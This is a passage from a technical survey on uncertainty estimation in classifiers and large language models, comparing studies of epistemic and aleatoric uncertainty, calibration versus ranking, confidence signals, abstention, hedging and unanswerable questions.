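Mutual information also depends on where in the probability range the members disagree. Two members that give melanoma probabilities of 40% and 60% have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that give 5% and 25% have 0.06 bits, although the gap is 20 percentage points in both cases. *An Isotropic Approach* therefore measures the variance of each class probability across the members, which is 0.01 for both pairs.

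### Do the two parts separate?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and tested them on 13 tasks. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 with each method and repeated the best settings five times. They left out one method because of memory and stability problems. Twelve of the methods produce several predictions, or a distribution over predictions, so the formula applies to them.

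For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A second decomposition formula gave similar results.

Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet and models have less training data for them. Mucsányi and colleagues used labels from several people per image to estimate that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45. The way the two parts are calculated may explain some of the rest. If two ensemble members both give 99% to the same class, they have little room to disagree, and both parts are close to zero. If they give 60% and 80%, the aleatoric part rises to 0.85 bits and the epistemic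 part to 0.03 bits.

Jaeger and colleagues looked for the separation by making 50 dropout passes per image and using expected entropy and mutual information as separate confidence scores. Expected entropy should be better on familiar images and mutual information better on new classes. The first prediction was generally right, but the second was not. For a convolutional network tested on new species in wildlife photographs, mutual information gave an AURC of 218 and expected entropy 175 (AURC is multiplied by 1,000 throughout this section, and lower is better). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the new classes, mutual information gave 453 and expected entropy 429. Mutual information was slightly better when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, at 535 against 544.

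Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts can work while a model is still learning. Hofman and colleagues ran a set of decision trees on a stream of data whose inputs changed abruptly. The epistemic part rose briefly and fell again as the trees learned about the new inputs, while the aleatoric part stayed high because the new labels were noisy. Mucsányi and colleagues tested networks that had finished training on large datasets, where epistemic uncertainty may be low.

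### Which scores are best at which task?

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each method's scores without requiring them to come from the decomposition. For predicting errors on ordinary ImageNet images, most methods' AUROC was within 0.014 of the plain network's. To test epistemic uncertainty, they mixed ordinary images with an equal number of moderately corrupted ones and measured how well each score separated the two. The Mahalanobis detector separated them best but could not distinguish right from wrong answers on ordinary images.

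Its lead on corrupted images is less impressive because the researchers had fitted the detector using corruptions of the same severity, and the lead disappeared when they raised the severity by one level. DDU, which also measures how typical an image's features are, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

For aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each score with the disagreement among human annotators. Almost all methods had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46, but the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to human disagreement. The researchers see an opportunity to use it with a plain network's uncertainty as a separated pair, because the two have a rank correlation of only 0.15. Random numbers would also have a low correlation with the network's uncertainty, so the pair is useful only if the Mahalanobis score still works on changes it was not fitted to.

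Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and new classes. These are the AURCs for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69 | 79 | 83 |
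| Unfamiliar subtypes | 70 | 86 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis score was better for two of the three sets of new classes, but its AURC for unfamiliar subtypes was more than twice that of the MSP. Across all the datasets, the MSP or its average over dropout passes was best or nearly best for everything except new classes, so no published method beat these baselines across the whole range.

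The comparison by Hofman and colleagues covers 23 methods. They ranked inputs by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, so they already allowed each method two different scores. The first column below is the average accuracy on accepted images over all rejection rates, and the others are AUROCs for familiar against new classes. All the results are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

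| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Vector scaling | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.738 |
| Label smoothing | 0.905 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| Label relaxation | 0.927 | 0.780 | 0.777 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
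| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The single network was close to the best at selective prediction but clearly behind at far OOD detection. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble, without further training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that they give each class, considers every distribution within those limits, and measures epistemic uncertainty as the range of their entropies. This improved OOD detection but slightly worsened selective prediction.

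None of the calibration methods improved selective prediction. Label relaxation, which stops penalising a network once its prediction is close enough to the label, matched the single network. Temperature scaling improved OOD detection but worsened selective prediction, probably because it changed how total uncertainty ranks the images, since it doesn't change the predicted classes. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling made little difference, but label smoothing lowered the far OOD AUROC from 0.912 to 0.830.

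In active learning on two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues found that choosing examples to label by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more labels can reduce. No method beat a plain network given labels for the examples where its top two probabilities were closest, and most did not beat a plain network given random examples. The researchers suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they were more accurate whichever images they received.

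### Evidential methods

Evidential deep learning tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one pass through one network. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes, with

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

where p_k is the probability of class k and u is the epistemic uncertainty. With evidence of 7, 1 and 1 for three classes, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and u is 0.25. With no evidence at all, each class gets one third and u is 1. A network can also express a well-supported tie: evidence of 99 for each class gives the same equal probabilities, but u is only 0.01. A posterior network works in a similar way, but bases the evidence on how many training examples of each class resemble the input.

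In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, both methods had considerably higher AUROCs than the plain network for separating right answers from wrong ones. But they were also less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. Hofman and colleagues found both methods worse than a single network at all three tasks in the table.

An applied study of ultrasound images gives a more mixed picture. Song and colleagues trained the same small network with ordinary and evidential losses, ten times each, to recognise ten conditions across several organs. They ranked the predictions of both by MSP. As OOD images, they used fetal scans for the main dataset and lung scans for the second:

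| Training | AURC, main dataset | AURC, second dataset | AUROC, fetal scans | AUROC, lung scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51 | 3 | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| Evidential | 88 | 10 | 0.961 | 0.930 |

The two versions classified about equally well, so most of the AURC gap on the main dataset probably comes from better ranking. Song and colleagues chose ordinary training with temperature scaling for classifying familiar organs, but did not endorse it as safe for unfamiliar scans, because the result depended on which scans they used. Their datasets also lacked patient identifiers, so images of one patient may have appeared in both training and test data.

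### Does success at one task predict success at another?

Mucsányi and colleagues found mostly moderate correlations between the methods' results on different tasks, but how well a method detected corrupted images had little relation to its other results. Accuracy after abstention largely reflected the classifier's initial accuracy.

Better calibration again did not mean better ranking. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which estimates a distribution over a trained network's parameters, were no better than the plain network at predicting errors but had much lower ECEs. Jaeger and colleagues showed that scores other than the MSP can also be well calibrated once Platt scaling turns them into probabilities. The Mahalanobis score was among those that gave competitive results for the transformer.

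Better calibration can accompany worse OOD detection. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an ensemble of three Vision Transformers on ImageNet. Temperature scaling lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.03 to 0.01 and barely changed its AURC (44.4 to 44.1), but its AUROC for far OOD images fell from 0.921 to 0.912. Temperature scaling had improved OOD detection with Hofman and colleagues' ResNet-50, so the effect depends on the model and the score.

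Robustness to corruption also varied by dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions stayed almost constant on ImageNet as corruption increased, even when accuracy fell below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 the AUROC fell along with accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may explain the difference.

Undetected errors can become more common even when an uncertainty estimate ranks predictions equally well. For example, if a classifier's accuracy falls from 78.5% to 25% while its AUROC stays at 0.85, its AUGRC, the average share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, rises from 0.05 to 0.31.

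### Limits of the comparisons

Most of this evidence comes from image classification with a few types of network. For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues both used a ResNet-50. Results also often fail to carry over from one dataset to another. In nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. When Hofman and colleagues tested near OOD detection, DDU did better than the single network on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.899 against 0.872, but worse on ImageNet, with 0.681 against 0.777.

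A similar conflict between tasks appeared when networks labelled every pixel of a driving scene. Lafage and colleagues found that dropout improved a network's OOD AUROC from 0.813 to 0.832, but worsened its AURC from 7.9 to 10.1 and its ECE from 0.5% to 1.5%. A deep ensemble improved both OOD detection and AURC, but its ECE of 1.6% was also worse than the original network's.

Tests of aleatoric uncertainty need several human labels per image. Mucsányi and colleagues knew of only two larger datasets that had them, both for classification. Epistemic uncertainty has no such reference, so researchers judge estimates of it by how well they perform on tasks such as OOD detection.

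### Are poor measures to blame?

Better measures of epistemic uncertainty might improve results on these tasks. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed six measures from the same sets of predictions, using six types of model and ten runs of each. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the new classes, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.766. A measure based on the distance between the members' predictions and a central one reached 0.817, and the generalised Hartley measure, which considers sets of classes that the predictions leave open, reached 0.830. For selective prediction on CIFAR-10, these three measures performed almost equally, with average accuracies of 0.981 to 0.982.

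The range of entropies, which worked well for Hofman and colleagues, was the worst measure in most of these tests. It can have the same value for very different amounts of disagreement. If two members give "benign" probabilities of 90% and 50%, the range is 0.53 bits, the same as for 90% and 10%. The generalised Hartley measure avoids this, but it requires a calculation for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 10³⁰¹.

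A deeper objection is that disagreement cannot reveal mistakes that all the members share. *Position* (2025) calls epistemic uncertainty estimation methods "fundamentally incomplete" and argues that this shared bias inflates the aleatoric estimate instead. It adds that many methods capture only the randomness of training, such as different starting parameters, and miss the uncertainty from limited data.

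In the earlier example, the model gave all 1,000 lesions a 5% probability of melanoma, although the true rate was 21% for 200 of them and 1% for the rest. If every member of an ensemble gives the same 5%, the epistemic estimate is zero. The aleatoric estimate is 0.29 bits, but the true average aleatoric uncertainty is 0.21 bits. The difference is the grouping loss, measured here with log loss, and the formula counts it as noise in the data.

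*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that epistemic estimates can still be trustworthy locally if a model satisfies epistemic calibration, a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. It proves that the spread of such a model's predictions cannot encode bias. The spread also contains no information about the label beyond the average prediction. If so, adding the spread to the averaged probabilities would not help predict such a model's errors, which is consistent with the strong results of simple softmax scores.

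*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still uses mutual information because it has worked well in practice, while accepting that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated.

Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not suit every task. In the earlier example with two bell curves, it would be close to zero for the inputs 0 and 8 after enough training, but a failure predictor should reject 0 and an OOD detector should flag 8.

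## Do these distinctions hold for large language models?

Large language models show the same gap between calibration and discrimination. A score that is useful for detecting wrong answers can also be poor at detecting questions that have no right answer. Free text makes confidence harder to define. Because developers rarely disclose their training data, it is often unclear which inputs are out of distribution.

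A language model works as a classifier at each step, using the text so far to give a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D work much like an image classifier's softmax outputs. In free text, "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" can all be correct answers to the same question, and the model divides its probability among them, so none of its outputs is the probability that the answer is right.

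### Where the confidence score comes from

The probability a language model assigns to a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36. Long answers therefore tend to get low scores, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead, which in this example gives a geometric mean of 0.71 per token. How well the average separates right from wrong answers depends on which tokens it includes. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged over the short answer alone, and 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model wrote, including the formatting.

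**Stated confidence** is a number or phrase, such as "80%" or "fairly confident", that the model gives when the user asks how sure it is. This method can be used even with commercial models that return only text. In a related method, P(True), the user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the logits of the tokens "True" and "False".

**Agreement among samples**, also called self-consistency, is a score equal to the share of a model's sampled answers to the same question that match the most common answer. The answers can differ because language models can pick tokens at random according to their probabilities.

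**Semantic entropy.** This method, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, use it as follows:

1. Sample K answers to one question.
2. Take the answers in order. Put each one in the first group whose first member has the same meaning, or start a new group if there is none. A matching rule or another language model makes the comparison.
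3. Let P_m be the share of answers in group m.
4. Calculate SE = −Σ_m P_m ln P_m.

Suppose six of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy (SE) is 0.90, and exp(−SE) converts it to a confidence score of 0.41. If the six correct answers used three different wordings, two answers each, a method that compared only wording would give an entropy of 1.56. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time gets an entropy of zero, so the method misses the error, as an ensemble does when its members share a mistake.

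A **probe** is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It requires access to those activations and a set of graded answers to train on.

Combining two of these signals can help more than collecting additional samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These are the average AUROCs for right against wrong answers, published in March 2026:

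| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either one, which matters because each sample requires another full chain of reasoning.

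### What does stated confidence measure?

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how the user asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were only 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

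In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above two thirds. Models had given a confidence number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 27% of those.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects whether a model will stand by its answer. Four models without extended reasoning answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". Verbal ratings on a ten-step scale predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, and their AUROCs for the later choice were higher by a median of 0.13. Token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of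 0.62 to 0.80 and predicted the later choice about equally well. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also followed the later choice more closely than correctness.

### Calibration without ranking, and the reverse

Two studies from late 2026 used the Murphy decomposition to separate calibration from resolution. Ghosh and colleagues first measured ECEs of 0.036 to 0.043 for stated confidence, a probe and agreement among samples, but each figure came from a different set of questions. The table compares the signals on the 842 questions that had all three. Alves and Vermeersch tested one model with 2 billion parameters, almost entirely on questions whose answers appear in a given passage.

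| Study | Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| | Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| | Agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Alves and Vermeersch | Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| | Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 |

In both studies, the signal with the lowest resolution had one of the lowest ECEs. Stated confidence in the first study stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like Model A's constant 0.70. In the second study, the probe's Brier score was no better than the score from always forecasting the average accuracy. However, perfect recalibration could lower the probe's score to about 0.09, compared with about 0.14 for stated confidence.

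Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis. In August 2026, the model listed problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and gave its chance for each. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its forecasts averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would give.

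The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The AUROC for solved against unsolved problems was 0.714, although with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.1. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

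Other results are weaker evidence of a conflict between the two properties than they first appear. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared more than ten methods on 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models. One method had the best AUROC, 0.672, and another had the best ECE, 0.148. The researchers call this a persistent trade-off, but the method with the best ECE had an AUROC of 0.670, only 0.002 below the best. More importantly, no method ranked answers well. Stated confidence did worse than the best method on each measure, with an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279. The benchmark left out agreement among samples because of the computation it requires.

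ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions. In the results, published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would earn. The paper says that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference too small to show in three decimal places, and the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone.

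Average overconfidence can also hide differences between easy and hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, May 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

### The cost of abstaining

A system that must make few errors may have to withhold many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROCs for factual questions in May 2026 and found most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

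Out of 100 questions, this model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong. After abstaining, it gives about 36 right answers and two wrong, and withholds 39 right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. Much of the evidence in the review comes from older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and Del and colleagues found higher values in mathematics. The simulation also assumes one distribution of scores, and another with the same AUROC could give a different loss.

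In languages with less training data, a model may have to withhold many more answers because its confidence ranks them poorly. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026) tested seven open models on the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 51%.

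Recalibrating each model in each language with Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage stayed at 7.5% because the scaling did not change the ranking of answers by confidence.

It is less clear why the ranking is worse. The questions may be harder for the models in these languages, and confidence also separates correct from incorrect answers poorly on hard questions in English, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly compared African-language and English answers to questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so this comparison cannot show whether the confidence signal itself is weaker.

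### Better abstention and new scoring rules

One remedy is to improve the score used to decide which answers to withhold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-14B and a recalibrated version of P(True). They then trained a "selector", an adapted copy of the model, on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were right. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, the system therefore gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong answers in both cases.

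The gain did not carry over reliably to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector beat P(True) there, but it did worse under the study's scoring rule than a system that never answers.

Another proposal is to change how benchmarks score guesses. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is always worth making. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 for penalising errors so that admitting uncertainty can pay off. Terven and colleagues use this rule:

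- A right answer scores 1 − τ.
- A wrong answer scores −τ.
- "I don't know" scores 0.

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so this is Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 1 − τ. With τ = 0.85, the 30% guess has an expected score of −0.55.

Terven and colleagues point out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can estimate p. They also used the rule as a reward to train Qwen3-14B directly, in several variants, and found no consistent gain. This is limited evidence against the proposal, since each training run used only 504 questions. They also didn't test whether new benchmark rules would lead developers to build different models.

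### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only right answers, so confident and uncertain errors receive the same reward. Some methods therefore train a model to state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches the outcome. Yu and colleagues object that stated confidence varies between differently worded versions of the same answer. They instead train a model so that agreement among its sampled answers becomes a better sign of correctness.

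Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to each training question. On top of the reward for being right, each answer earns

- p̂ if it is right
- 1 − p̂ if it is wrong

where p̂ is the share of the other seven answers that have the same meaning. Suppose five answers are right and three are wrong. Each right answer agrees with four others and earns 4/7, or 0.57. If the three wrong answers are all different, each earns 1. If they are all the same, each earns only 5/7, or 0.71, so the model has an incentive not to settle on one wrong answer.

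The table averages the results for three models on four sets of factual questions:

| Training method | Confidence score | ECE | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Semantic entropy | 0.211 | 0.759 |
| Reward for right answers only | Semantic entropy | 0.216 | 0.766 |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | 0.182 | 0.693 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated confidence | 0.151 | 0.780 |
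| CSR | Semantic entropy | 0.116 | 0.836 |

RLCR, which trains stated confidence, had better calibration than the original models but worse ranking. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the confidence score, so RLCR may not have damaged the models' existing ranking ability. CSR improved both measures, but on the dataset used for training it was slightly less accurate than a method that rewarded only correct answers (27.0% against 30.8% for the Llama model). Users must also sample several answers to get CSR's confidence score.

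### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that models should still give answers they are uncertain about, but with "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the wording matches the model's internal uncertainty. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might give a conflicting one. This doesn't require the model to detect every error, because the wording has to reflect how consistently the model answers, not whether the answer is correct.

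Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Abstaining would hide 60 right answers along with 40 wrong ones, whereas hedging would show all 100 with a warning that each may be wrong. Yona and colleagues would not call the 40 hedged errors "hallucinations", a term they reserve for errors that a model presents confidently.

Current models seem far from this goal. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with agreement among samples and with a probe's output. Yona and colleagues cite promising results from prompting, fine-tuning and changes to internal activations. But they warn that a model may learn to imitate hedging, for example by adding "I might be mistaken" whenever a question mentions something rare.

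Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users may prefer decisive answers, and reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything. Another objection is that better probes might reveal a reliable internal sign of truth, which would reduce the drawbacks of abstaining. They doubt that such a sign exists for every obscure fact.

Hedging also leaves the reader to work out which answers are more likely to be right. Seeing the 100 answers helps a doctor who can check them, but a doctor who can't must accept or ignore them all, because they carry the same warning. And if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a faithful description of its uncertainty will express confidence in that answer.

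### Questions without an answer

For language models, the nearest equivalent of an input from a new class is a question with no correct answer. Some questions leave out necessary information, and others rest on a false premise, such as "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets that covers six reasons why a question may be unanswerable. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model cannot score well by always abstaining. According to *EARS* (2026), even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain on this benchmark. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that extended reasoning can make this worse.

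*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) tested whether one score can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models tested, which have 2 to 14 billion parameters. The SelfAware dataset contains answerable and unanswerable questions, and the CREPE dataset contains questions from Reddit, some of which have false premises.

| Signal | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable, SelfAware | Sound against false premises, CREPE |
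|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Probe | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Token probabilities were somewhat useful for predicting wrong answers but almost no use for detecting false premises. The probes appeared nearly perfect on SelfAware, but a simple classifier given only the question's words also did well there, because the unanswerable questions cover different topics from the answerable ones. CREPE's questions all come from one source, so the probes' lower scores there are a better measure of their performance. Asking the models directly whether a premise was sound gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for the fifth.

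As with images, separate scores for detecting unanswerable questions and wrong answers can work better than a single score. Wagner set limits of 15% on answers to unanswerable questions and 50% on wrong answers. Under these limits, an 8-billion-parameter model kept 75% of its correct answers with a separate threshold for each problem, compared with 31% with a single threshold on confidence. The 50% limit is very loose, however, because the small models tested were often wrong.

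A probe can also help a model challenge false premises. When Wagner prompted a model to check premises, it challenged sound premises as well as false ones. Using that prompt only on questions the probe flagged tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### New subjects and new wordings

Confidence scores often get worse on unfamiliar subjects, although it is hard to know what a model's training data included. Researchers can more easily control the data used for a probe or a training method. CSR raised AUROC by an average of 0.13 on the dataset used for training but by only 0.06 on the other three. Alves and Vermeersch likewise found that their probe transferred only modestly to new datasets. Nearly all the methods that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested were badly calibrated on a set of medical exam questions.

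Robustness to rewording applies to both the answer and the confidence score. The tests of question formats suggest that a model may give the same answer to two versions of a prompt but state very different confidence, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. Semantic entropy removes one source of variation by grouping answers with the same meaning, but rewording the question can still change which answers the model produces.

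### Agents that act over many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which search the web, run code and take other actions over many steps, so small risks of error add up. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and never corrects an error, it has only a 61% chance of completing the task successfully. A confidence score can prevent some of these failures if the agent can use it to choose which steps to check.

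Yona and colleagues argue that access to a search engine makes uncertainty estimates more useful, because an agent has to decide when to search and whether to trust the result. They cite studies in which agents searched far more often than necessary. Benchmarks that score only the final answer don't reveal this, since a needless search can still lead to a right answer. Alves and Vermeersch propose that companies place a threshold outside the agent, so that the system carries out high-scoring decisions and sends the rest to a person.

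Some evidence suggests that models already use internal confidence to guide their choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction in the internal activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Shifting the activations towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and shifting them the other way made it abstain more often. The experiment tested single decisions, so it doesn't show that an agent can manage its uncertainty over a long task.

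ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were for much longer work. From August 12 to September 1, 2026, instances of the model searched the literature, ran calculations and reviewed one another's proofs. Its forecasts implied about 54 solutions, six times as many as it found. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification of a problem for a nearly complete proof. Such forecasts are also hard to recalibrate, because three weeks of work produced only 87 outcomes, nine of them successes.
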